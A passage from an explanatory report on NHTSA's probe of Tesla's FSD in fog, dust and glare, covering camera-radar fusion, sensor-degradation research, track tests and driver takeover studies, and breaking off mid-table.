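Fog makes the weighting more difficult because it changes the camera's error. With the errors above, the correct weights are 20 percent for the camera and 80 percent for the radar. If fog raises the camera's error to 40 metres and the software keeps those weights, the combined error rises to about 8 metres. The radar alone would still be accurate to 1 metre, so software that detected the change could keep the combined error at about 1 metre by giving the camera almost no weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that current systems rely heavily on camera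 features, and warns that fixed methods of combining sensors cannot respond to a gradual loss of quality.

A car with radar therefore also needs to detect when its cameras have failed, and NHTSA doubts that FSD can do this. Adding radar might achieve little if the software keeps relying on a blinded camera.

When the sensors disagree about whether anything is there, averaging their reports makes no sense, because a car is either blocking the lane or not. The answer to Musk's question about which sensor wins depends on the conditions. If the radar reports an obstacle in 90 percent of cases where a stopped car blocks the lane, and in 5 percent of cases where there is only a bridge or sign, its report multiplies the odds of a stopped car by 18. If the camera in clear air misses 1 percent of stopped cars and correctly reports an empty lane 99 percent of the time, its report of an empty lane divides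 the odds by 99, which outweighs the radar's report. If the camera misses 60 percent of stopped cars in fog but is still right about empty lanes 99 percent of the time, the same report divides the odds by only 1.65, and the two reports together raise them about elevenfold.

Stopped cars are rare, so even an elevenfold increase may not justify hard braking. It might well justify slowing down or alerting the driver.

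Real systems also have to match each radar echo to the right object in the image. If the software matches an echo from a sign to a car in the next lane, it gets the wrong distance for the car. If it fails to match two detections of the same car, it may track two cars instead of one. In Cheng and Cao's clear-weather test in a parking lot, the camera tracker missed 3.65 percent of objects and the radar tracker missed 21.91 percent, while the combined system missed none. But false detections rose from almost nothing to 3.83 percent with the combined system. On a score that counts every kind of error equally, it did very slightly worse than the camera alone.

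In light rain on real streets, the combination performed slightly better. The experiment was small and the equipment stood on a tripod, so it is weak evidence about highway driving. But it shows how adding radar can lower a system's overall score in good conditions, which may be what Tesla's engineers were seeing in 2021. Results also depend on how the data are combined. In *RADLER* (2025), simply adding map data to radar data produced ghost objects, and a different way of joining them gave more reliable results.

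Other developers accept the difficulty but still favor using more sensors. In 4brad's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, agreed that more sensors bring more work and more noise, but said these problems are solvable and the benefit is worth the trouble. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich argued that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. His argument holds only if the sensors' errors have different causes. Fog blinds both cameras and lidar, so radar supplies most of the independent information in those conditions.

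Musk's claim may well be true of the radar and software Tesla had in 2021, but that does not mean a better radar, or better software for combining radar and camera data, would make a Tesla less safe in fog.

### Why a blinded camera can report an empty road

Object-detection software uses edges, shapes and textures to find cars. Thick fog hides these and leaves a smooth, pale image. An empty road under a pale sky also looks fairly smooth. Unless the software separately estimates visibility, it reports no cars both when the lane is clear and when fog is hiding a lorry.

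Fauzan and Surya tested how fog affects five small artificial intelligence models that answer questions about images. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked each model to identify an object inside a red box, choosing from four options. At a visual range of about 2 metres, the models did little better than guessing, but four of them still had an average confidence between 68 and 84 percent. The fifth had low confidence throughout, even when it was usually right.

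The results were starker when the researchers asked whether a particular object was in the box. The models answered "No" almost every time they were shown a blank grey image. In the thickest fog, three models for which Fauzan and Surya gave a breakdown also answered "No" at least 99 percent of the time when the object was there, with an average confidence of 92 percent or more.

FSD is a different kind of system, and Tesla built software specifically to detect poor visibility. The experiment offers some support for that approach. When the researchers added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" to the identification question, four models chose it 85 to 97 percent of the time at a visual range of about 8 metres, so the images evidently contained enough information to recognise the fog. But a detector that works well on one task can fail on a closely related one. When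 asked whether a named object was present, the same four models chose that option at most 10 percent of the time.

Testing can miss the problem too. The researchers found that a widely used set of artificial fog images, graded from 1 to 5, corresponded to visual ranges of 55 to 110 metres. Even grade 5 hardly affected the models, because the scenes were typically about 14 metres deep. On a highway, an object 60 metres away would keep less than 2 percent of its contrast at a visual range of 55 metres. The results of a "severe fog" test are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far away the objects were.

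A camera can sometimes measure the fog directly. If lane markings that are equally bright in clear air have a contrast of 0.40 at 20 metres and 0.12 at 50 metres, the formula for contrast gives a β of about 0.04 and a visual range of about 97 metres. This method needs markings or other familiar features at known distances, and a dust cloud may hide them all at once. Counting saturated pixels is easy but can miss glare, because stray light can wash out an image without saturating any pixels.

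Radar could provide a check that does not depend on light. If it tracks a moving car 60 metres ahead and the camera software detects an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the car could slow down or alert the driver before working out which. On an empty stretch of foggy road, though, there is no car to reveal a mismatch between the sensors, and the first strong echo may come from a stopped vehicle that the radar software filters out.

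## What controlled tests of cameras, radar and lidar have found

Sensors and software can perform well below what physics allows, and experiments can measure the shortfall if the visibility is known. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) reports that real driving datasets typically lack that information, so the researchers added artificial fog to existing photographs and lidar scans, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres.

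Adding artificial fog to sensor data leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so any fall in a system's score comes from the fog, but the result depends on how the researchers modelled it. *FogDrive* adds fog to its camera and lidar data and leaves its radar data untouched, on the assumption that the effect on a 77-gigahertz radar is negligible. The physics supports that choice, but anyone who compares sensors on this dataset is assuming radar's advantage in fog rather than measuring it.

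Other researchers have recorded sensor data in real bad weather. Bijelic and colleagues published an early dataset of this kind, *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, in 2020. K-Radar, which combines a camera and lidar with an imaging radar, followed in 2022. Its recordings are labelled by weather, such as "fog" or "heavy snow", and not by how much was visible in the camera image. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) re-sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by the state of that image. The view was clear in 21, hidden in 9 and partly usable in the other 28. Some of the blockage was snow or rain on the lens. A Tesla's wipers might clear this from the glass in front of its forward cameras.

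### Fog and snow

In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, Hamilton and Heckman (2026) used K-Radar to train AI models to list the objects ahead. Some models used camera images and others used radar. The training data came from 12 sequences, about 7,500 frames in total, none of which contained fog. The fog test used a single sequence of 597 frames from a mountain road in daylight.

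They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall R, the share of real objects that the model reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The camera model scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while two radar models stayed above 0.44 in every condition. More than 90 percent of the object types the camera model reported in fog and light snow were not in the scene. In thick fog, by contrast, Fauzan and Surya's camera models mostly missed objects that were there.

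The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. Hamilton and Heckman had only one sequence for each kind of bad weather, and they trained the camera model differently from the radar models, so they did not present the result as a controlled comparison of sensors. The reference labels also came from lidar, which fog weakens. A camera model trained on plenty of fog, as Tesla's may be, could do much better. The radar models were not especially good either, and the best scored 0.54 overall.

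Adding sensors did not always improve detection. Park and colleagues added a camera to two existing systems that combined lidar and radar. The camera improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made the results worse. They then trained the software to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to give less weight to the unreliable parts, reducing it to as little as a fifth for the worst. This raised average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone.

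The software learned to recognise unreliable parts of the camera image by comparing them with lidar and radar data, but once trained, it needed only the image. A manufacturer of camera-only cars could therefore use a similar method if it had suitable recordings from test vehicles with more sensors. Park and colleagues did not test a camera-only system, since their complete system always had lidar and radar to fall back on.

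*Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) used camera images to help label objects in radar data and tested the method in artificial fog. Adding radar information gave no improvement over the camera alone in lighter fog, at intensities of 0.02 and 0.04, but it generally helped in denser fog, at 0.15. If these numbers are extinction coefficients per metre, they correspond to visual ranges of about 196, 98 and 26 metres.

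A car travelling at 65 miles an hour needs slightly more than 98 metres to stop, so fog that reduces visual range to 98 metres is not light by highway standards. The result is good evidence that a camera can remain useful in such fog, at least for nearby objects, but it does not show that the camera can recognise a stopped car in time to stop from that speed.

*4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, concludes that fog and smoke generally affect lidar more than they affect cameras or radar. In a simulation for *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), an ordinary lidar in clear air detected an approaching car about 5.8 seconds before it arrived. In fog with a density setting of 25 percent, the warning time fell to about 4.5 seconds, and at 50 percent it was shorter still.

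Part of lidar's loss may come from software. *Fog-FWL* (2026) tested a real lidar in artificial fog and found that standard processing, which looks for peaks in the returning light, discarded most of the returns from objects when the fog was dense. The researchers want to recover objects from the full signal instead, but have not yet published results for that method or tested it in natural fog.

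### Sun glare

Researchers have published fewer controlled tests of glare than of fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found in simulated drives that the height of the sun strongly affected how well the software recognised what was ahead. In one run with severe glare and an altered stop sign, the software gave no reliable information within the distance needed for safety. A glare test has to specify the sun's position, because a car that passes one test facing the sun could still fail when the sun is slightly lower.

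Glare can also make a system detect obstacles that do not exist. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes tests of a robot with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view. The robot completed all its trips without glare, but only 81.5 percent under moderate glare and 28.6 percent under severe glare, because it kept stopping for phantom obstacles. Its emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 metres.

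When the researchers added software that gave less weight to unreliable measurements, the robot completed 91.4 percent of its trips under severe glare. Results from a small robot are poor evidence of how a Tesla would perform at highway speed, but the experiment shows why manufacturers also worry about false detections.

### Detecting that the camera has lost its view

Most of these experiments measured how well a system finds cars and other objects, while NHTSA's allegation is about whether FSD detects when it can no longer find them. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) tested a monitor built for a similar purpose.

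The monitor gives each camera image a health score from 0 to 1. Aher trained it on street photographs with twelve kinds of artificial damage, including fog, rain, glare and motion blur, but not dust. To test it, he raised the severity of each kind of damage from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran a separate object detector on the same images. He counted a warning when the health score fell below 0.8, and a failure when the detector lost 20 percent of its accuracy.

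The warning came 0.5 severity units before the detector failed in fog, 0.7 in snow, 0.3 in rain and only 0.1 with motion blur. Neither the detector's own confidence nor three standard measures of image quality gave any warning before it failed. This supports Tesla's decision to build separate software for detecting poor visibility.

The warning time a driver gets from a lead of 0.5 severity units depends on how quickly visibility worsens. If a car enters a fog bank and the severity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten seconds, the driver gets five seconds. If it enters a dust cloud and visibility collapses within one second, the driver gets half a second, even if the monitor recognises dust as readily as fog.

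Under glare, the detector never reached the failure threshold, even at the highest severity, but the monitor still issued warnings. The monitor's target score for glare of severity *s* is (1 − *s*)^1.65, which falls below 0.8 when *s* is about 0.13. Four other kinds of damage also triggered warnings without a failure. A driver might consider all of these warnings to be false alarms.

These warnings might not all be false, because Aher measured average accuracy over many objects, and glare could hide one pedestrian while barely affecting that average. But Aher acknowledges that too many false warnings are a risk and that each manufacturer would have to set its own thresholds.

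Aher trained the monitor only on images with artificial damage, but it identified fog, rain and snow in real photographs with a balanced accuracy of 84.2 percent. This result does not show whether the monitor would warn at the right moment, because nobody had measured how badly the weather impaired the camera in each photograph.

Production cars differ widely in how they respond to a failing sensor. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested three unnamed models for an NHTSA-commissioned report, *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*. They placed materials in front of each car's radar to imitate lasting problems such as bad bumper repairs and road grime, then drove the car at 25 miles an hour towards a stationary dummy car.

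The first car's collision warning and automatic braking failed in 6 of 14 runs with these materials. When the researchers repeated the test with one of the strongest materials, the car reported a fault only after about three runs, or roughly 15 minutes. The second car never reported a fault, but its warning and braking worked in every run. The third reported faults even though both functions still worked. When a car reports no fault, its detection software may therefore have missed a problem, or the system may still be working well enough.

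The cars were probably not Teslas, since all three had a working forward radar and the researchers also fitted materials in front of the camera in separate tests. Fog also comes and goes much faster than a bad repair. Still, the first car's 15-minute delay is the kind of late warning NHTSA alleges. *VALISENS* (2025) describes a monitor meant to catch such faults earlier. It checks raw camera images for weather, dirt, ice and sensor defects, and its designers propose using the results to warn the driver or switch to other sensors.

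### Track tests of whole cars

AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four 2020 models, none of them Teslas, for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). To imitate rain, the researchers sprayed a litre of water a minute onto the windscreen with the wipers running, but the radar stayed dry. They then drove towards a stationary dummy car without braking.

AAA reported that 17 percent of the runs with spray at 25 miles an hour ended in a collision, as did 33 percent of those at 35. It left the Volkswagen out of the braking results after learning that the car's automatic braking used only radar.

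| Collisions | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, spray | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The RAV4 had five of the six collisions in simulated rain, so the averages reflect that model's weakness more than the performance of cameras in general. The Buick hit the dummy more often when its windscreen was dry. AAA stopped the RAV4's slower test after two impacts to avoid damage, and AAA's 17 percent collision rate appears to count the two cancelled runs as successful stops. Of the ten runs that took place, 20 percent ended in a collision.

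At 25 miles an hour, the RAV4 alerted the driver an average of 78 feet from the dummy with spray and 76 feet without it. In one wet run, it then began braking only 24 feet away, compared with about 58 feet in dry conditions. A system can therefore detect an obstacle at the usual distance and still brake too late.

AAA meant the spray to represent rain that wipers can partly clear, which may fall outside NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility. It also avoided low sun in every test and did not test fog. The results show that water on the glass can seriously affect some cars, but they are weak evidence about the conditions in the Tesla case.

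Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has added variations called robustness layers to its crash-avoidance tests for 2026. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of these variations affected a production camera and radar on a test track. They compared each sensor's output with satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. At night the camera detected the target much less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately, but darkness did not significantly affect the radar.

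The new protocol also includes fog, rain and sun glare, but it generally relies on data from public roads for these conditions, so Perez and colleagues did not test them. They concluded that manufacturers could meet most of the tested requirements by adjusting control software, without buying more accurate sensors. This supports the view that better software can overcome some sensor weaknesses, though not specifically in fog.

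### Mark Rober's video

The best-known test of a Tesla in poor visibility appeared in a YouTube video in March 2025. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla towards a child-sized dummy and compared the car with a Lexus fitted with lidar from Luminar. The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reported that the Tesla passed the test with blinding lights but failed those with simulated fog and heavy rain. In a final test, it drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Lexus avoided a collision in all six tests.

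The Tesla was using Autopilot, as Tangermann reported for Futurism, so the video is not evidence about FSD. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) complained that Rober had not disclosed the car's software version, model year or computer. Brad Ideas, a blog on self-driving cars, argued that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such situations and that Rober should have compared the Lexus with the best current system.

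The Express Tribune quoted a post on X alleging that no driver assistance was active when the car hit the wall. Rober published raw footage in reply, and Sportskeeda quoted him as saying that the system disengaged 17 frames before the impact, although he had not touched the pedals. At 30 frames a second, that is about 0.6 seconds. Other critics accused him of having a financial interest in Luminar, according to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*. Such an interest would be a reason to repeat the test independently, but would not by itself make the results wrong.

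Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the wall test with FSD on. InsideEVs reported that a Model Y with the older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2 failed and that Paul had to brake each time. A Tesla with version 13 passed, according to Tesla Oracle. The camera-only system's success shows how quickly a result can become outdated. But a painted wall tests whether software can judge depth in a clear image, so version 13 could pass and still perform badly in fog.

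The fog and light tests in Rober's video are the most useful for assessing poor visibility. They suggest that a camera-based system can cope with one strong light and still miss a child in fog. But artificial lights may affect a camera differently from a low sun, and a pass or fail in fog of unknown density is much less informative than a measured detection distance. No known public test has measured how the current FSD software performs in fog, dust or sun glare.

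### The figures NHTSA asked Tesla to supply

Tesla may have the missing measurements. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for three performance figures, each in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance | How far away the system can register that something is there |
| Maximum classification distance | How far away it can recognise what the object is |
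| Accuracy of relative speed | How closely its estimate matches the rate at which the car is approaching the object |

FSD can detect an object at one distance and recognise it at another. In fog, it might detect a dark shape 90 metres ahead but not recognise it as a stopped lorry until 50 metres. At 65 miles an hour, the car covers those 40 metres in about 1.4 seconds. If the software brakes only for objects it has recognised, the detection distance makes it look safer than it is.

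Underestimating the speed of approach can also delay braking. A Tesla travelling at 29 metres per second will reach a stopped car 60 metres ahead in about 2.1 seconds. If the software estimates the speed of approach at 19 metres per second, it will calculate that the car has 3.2 seconds. Stowe and colleagues found that a camera with an unobstructed view had a recurring speed error of about 1 metre per second, which would change the estimate by less than a tenth of a second. NHTSA is examining, among other things, how much larger such errors become when FSD's cameras are used in fog.

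NHTSA also asked Tesla for the fog density. Without it, a detection distance "in fog" could have been measured in a thin mist. If Tesla has no performance figures for a condition, it must provide comparable test data or explain how and why it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions. NHTSA's list of conditions includes smoke but not dust, though dust is part of the alleged defect. Smoke may be a reasonable substitute for some purposes, but dust clouds can contain different particles and have sharper edges.

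The request covers the cameras and other sensors in each version of FSD's detection strategy from 2020 to 2026. In its answer, Tesla could therefore compare the radar it removed with the cameras that replaced it, under the same conditions. Even a large loss of detection range in fog would not by itself prove the alleged defect, but it would show how early FSD has to warn the driver. NHTSA has not published Tesla's answer.

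## What studies of drivers say about warnings and takeovers

How early FSD has to warn drivers also depends on how quickly they respond. NHTSA says FSD may fail to alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", but has not said how many seconds that is. Researchers have measured takeover times in more than a hundred experiments, mostly in driving simulators and with systems that ask the driver to take control. FSD drivers, however, are supposed to watch the road and step in even when the car gives no alert.

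### How quickly drivers take over

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times they collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes the spread between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers.

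The mean takeover time was 2.14 seconds with partial automation and 2.80 with higher levels. It was 2.25 seconds when a collision was close and 3.95 when there was little danger, because drivers tend to take longer when they have more time. For a Tesla approaching a stopped car in fog, a little over two seconds is therefore a better estimate than the overall mean of 2.72. But these times are measured only to the driver's first action, which may be a light touch of the brake.

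An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for crashes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning that a minority of people take much longer than the rest. In one condition of an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), tabulated in the review, people talking on the phone took 2.56 seconds on average to respond to a visual alert, with a standard deviation of 1.10 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, one driver in twenty would need more than about 4.6 seconds, during which a car at 65 miles an hour covers 134 metres.

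Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Audible alert, against a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
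| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Driver could anticipate the request, against could not | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at a fixed screen does, probably because the driver has to put the phone down and move a hand back to the wheel. At 65 miles an hour, the extra 1.33 seconds adds about 39 metres to the stopping distance.

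Simulators may not accurately measure how quickly drivers take over. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people who know they cannot be hurt may have less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, though the people in those cars were probably trained test drivers. On the other hand, the averages in the meta-analysis leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues concluded that simulator results may still correctly show which conditions slow people down, but advised against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe.

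### Takeovers on real roads

The best recent evidence from ordinary driving comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou gathered 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers, using equipment that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about two thirds of the recordings, the car's factory system was in control and openpilot only logged the data. They examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

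In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so the driver's action probably caused most of these disengagements. Drivers using partial automation are supposed to intervene this way, without waiting for the system to disengage. But because they often acted first, the recordings cannot be used to measure how long people take to respond to an alert.

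The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts had not resolved within five seconds. An alert is therefore too late if it leaves the driver only enough time to touch the brake.

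The researchers did not sort the takeovers by visibility or report separate results for FSD. Every recording shows a driver who took over, so the data exclude drivers who trusted the car and never intervened. NHTSA is concerned about those drivers.

### Short experiments and long drives

FSD can drive for hours without needing help, but simulator sessions are usually short and include many takeovers. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each participant practised for ten minutes and then went through nine takeovers. Each takeover request came at a random time, 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. A memory task distracted the participants while they waited, but they had little time to become bored and knew another request was coming.

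Drivers in these studies probably take over faster than they would on the road. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were a second faster on their second takeover. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of a long automated drive or of drowsiness, because too many of the original papers did not report either one.

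For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. Fifteen of them used the system for at least 90 percent of their driving. One had driven about a mile of a 600-mile trip by hand. Another said he had fallen asleep on the highway and "almost missed a few seconds", and a third said "you could zone out" during extended use.

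Others described the opposite. One participant said he never fully trusted FSD, because it would handle an intersection the same way 98 times and then do something different. Another had to relearn what the system could do after each software update. Unpredictable behaviour seems to have kept these drivers alert, so as FSD improves in ordinary conditions, its drivers may become less ready for the rare occasion when the cameras lose their view.

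The researchers recruited mostly through social media and personal referrals, so 17 interviews cannot show how common either attitude is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has gathered more evidence on drivers' habits. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some did so more often as they grew comfortable with the system.

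IIHS also found that many Autopilot users quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders. That result may not apply to current versions of FSD. TechSpot reported that Tesla now relies on a cabin camera, instead of regular pressure on the steering wheel, to check whether the driver is watching the road. The camera should catch a driver who is looking at a phone, but it is less clear whether it can catch one who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

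### Why the alert has to come before the obstacle

How much warning a driver needs depends on these response times and the car's braking distance. At 65 miles an hour, a car takes about 60 metres to stop under hard braking. The table adds the distance the car covers before the driver brakes. It shows what happens if a stopped car comes into view 100 metres ahead, at the limit of visibility in fog, and the alert sounds at that moment.

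| Driver's response time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 44 m | 104 m | 17 mph |
| 2.14 s, the Level 2 mean | 62 m | 122 m | 40 mph |
| 2.5 s | 73 m | 133 m | 48 mph |
| 4 s | 116 m | 177 m | 65 mph |

Even the quickest of these drivers hits the stopped car, and the one who takes four seconds reaches it before braking. These figures also reflect a best case, in which the software recognises the car at the very edge of visibility, where almost no contrast remains. If the software needs 10 percent of the original contrast, it will not recognise the car until about 59 metres away. A driver who then responds in 1.5 seconds will hit the car at about 56 miles an hour.

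A better-designed alert cannot fix this. The car covers the visible 100 metres in 3.4 seconds, while the studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the recommended times left 6 seconds after the driver had taken control. These recommendations are for systems that let the driver look away, so an attentive FSD driver should need less. But even in 5 seconds the car travels 145 metres, well beyond what anyone can see in such fog.

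The alert therefore has to respond to the fog itself. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond can stop within 100 metres only if the car is going no faster than about 53 miles an hour. If the driver is going 65 and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, responding and slowing to 53 takes about 5 seconds and 140 metres. An alert that comes that far before the thick fog lets the driver enter it slowly enough to stop in time. This is feasible when fog thickens gradually, but much harder when the car runs into a dust cloud.

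Glare creates a different problem, because the driver may see a stopped car clearly and expect FSD to brake for it. If FSD normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it would begin about 141 metres away. The driver has to brake hard by 60 metres, which leaves 2.8 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing, decide that it won't, and press the pedal. Many drivers would manage this, but others would wait too long, because drivers who intervene early whenever FSD might be late lose much of the benefit of using it. With an earlier alert that the cameras were blinded, they would know not to wait.

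In March 2026, NHTSA criticized alerts that did not leave "adequate time for the driver to react". How much time is adequate depends on the car's speed, how far the driver can see and what the driver is doing.

Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when that time is unnecessarily long. A driver who gets an alert and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm. Fog alerts always carry this risk because they have to come while the road still looks clear.

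### The quieter "FSD Degraded" alert

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, for reasons that are not public. NHTSA requested any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene, and asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away or turn them off.

A reasonable argument for the change is that it could reduce alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alarms that are usually false or unimportant. Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms, and if each came with a red message and a chime, drivers might learn to ignore the sound, even in an emergency. Designers commonly use yellow for caution and keep red and sound for situations that need immediate action, and "FSD Degraded" may mean only that the driver should be more careful. Tesla was also working on a new version of its detection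 software from June 2024. If that version raised more alerts, Tesla would have had another reason to make each one less intrusive.

The case against the change is that a silent message works only if the driver looks at it. If a driver watches the road, as Tesla's manual requires, and glances at the screen every five seconds, he or she will take 2.5 seconds on average to notice a silent alert. At 65 miles an hour, the car travels 73 metres in that time. Drivers who are drowsy or looking at a phone need the alert most and may not see it at all.

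Experiments support the use of sound, though they disagree about how much it helps. The 1.41-second difference that Zhang and colleagues found comes from only a few studies. In their statistical model, which held other conditions constant, removing the sound raised a typical takeover time by about half a second, from 2.15 to 2.66 seconds. Yoon and colleagues found that adding sound to a visual alert saved 0.45 seconds, both for people on the phone and for people watching a video. Half a second is probably the safer estimate. A car at highway speed travels about 15 metres in that time, which is enough to avoid some crashes.

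Whether a chime makes alerts more effective depends on how drivers behave after months of alerts, which short experiments cannot measure. Suppose drivers notice 95 percent of alerts with a chime but, after many false alarms, act on only 40 percent of the ones they notice. They would respond to 38 alerts in 100. If they notice 60 percent of silent yellow alerts and act on 70 percent of those, they would respond to 42 in 100, and the silent alert would be slightly better. If they acted on half of the chimes they noticed, they would respond to about 48 in 100, and the chime would be better. Tesla could measure these rates in its own fleet.

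Evidence on annoyance supports the alarm-fatigue argument less than one might expect. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation. Some of those who had received attention reminders found them annoying, but the vast majority said the reminders were helpful and made them feel safer. This finding may not apply to visibility alerts, since people may tolerate a reminder better when they know they have looked away.

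Tesla could also avoid a chime for every alert by showing a silent yellow message when visibility starts to worsen and adding sound only if it keeps falling or the driver does not slow down. Tesla may already do this with other alerts. NHTSA asked for the colour, volume, duration and trigger of each alert, and Tesla's answers should show whether louder alerts follow quieter ones.

The change cannot have contributed to the fatal crash near Rimrock, which happened before it, in November 2023. There is no public information on whether any of the other eight crashes happened after the change.

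### What drivers believe about partial automation

An alert is also less useful to a driver who thinks the car can handle the situation. In the 2022 survey, IIHS questioned about 200 owners of cars with each of three driver-assistance systems. Fifty-three percent of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. IIHS suggested that design and marketing contributed to the differences, though the three groups of owners also differed in age and sex.

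The result shows that many experienced users misjudge what partial automation can do. But the Tesla owners were answering about Autopilot, and drivers who say they are comfortable doing something may not do it. The misunderstanding could be more common with FSD because it does far more of the driving than Autopilot, or less common if its mistakes on city streets remind drivers of its limits.

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) analysed a yearly survey designed to represent the US population. Drivers who knew something about vehicle automation increasingly preferred Level 2, trusted it more and had fewer concerns about it. Greater trust is good if the systems have improved as much as people think, but the survey did not test whether they had.

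The research company J.D. Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners online. According to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026), 58 percent correctly identified full automation, up from 43 percent. However, someone who can define full automation may still be unsure whether FSD qualifies.

None of these surveys covered whether FSD drivers think the cameras can see through fog, or what they would do when the "FSD Degraded" message appeared. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Mukherjee and colleagues, in which a participant recalled a storm so severe that people in the car could barely see through the windscreen, "but the car saw everything and drove perfectly". He may have been right about that drive, but when a car stays in its lane on a wet road with nothing in the way, the driver can't tell whether its cameras could have detected a stopped lorry. Uneventful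 trips in bad weather can therefore make drivers more confident without testing whether the cameras can detect obstacles.

### What Tesla tells drivers

NHTSA suspects that Tesla's own statements add to the confusion. The fifteen examples that NHTSA listed in July 2026 fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
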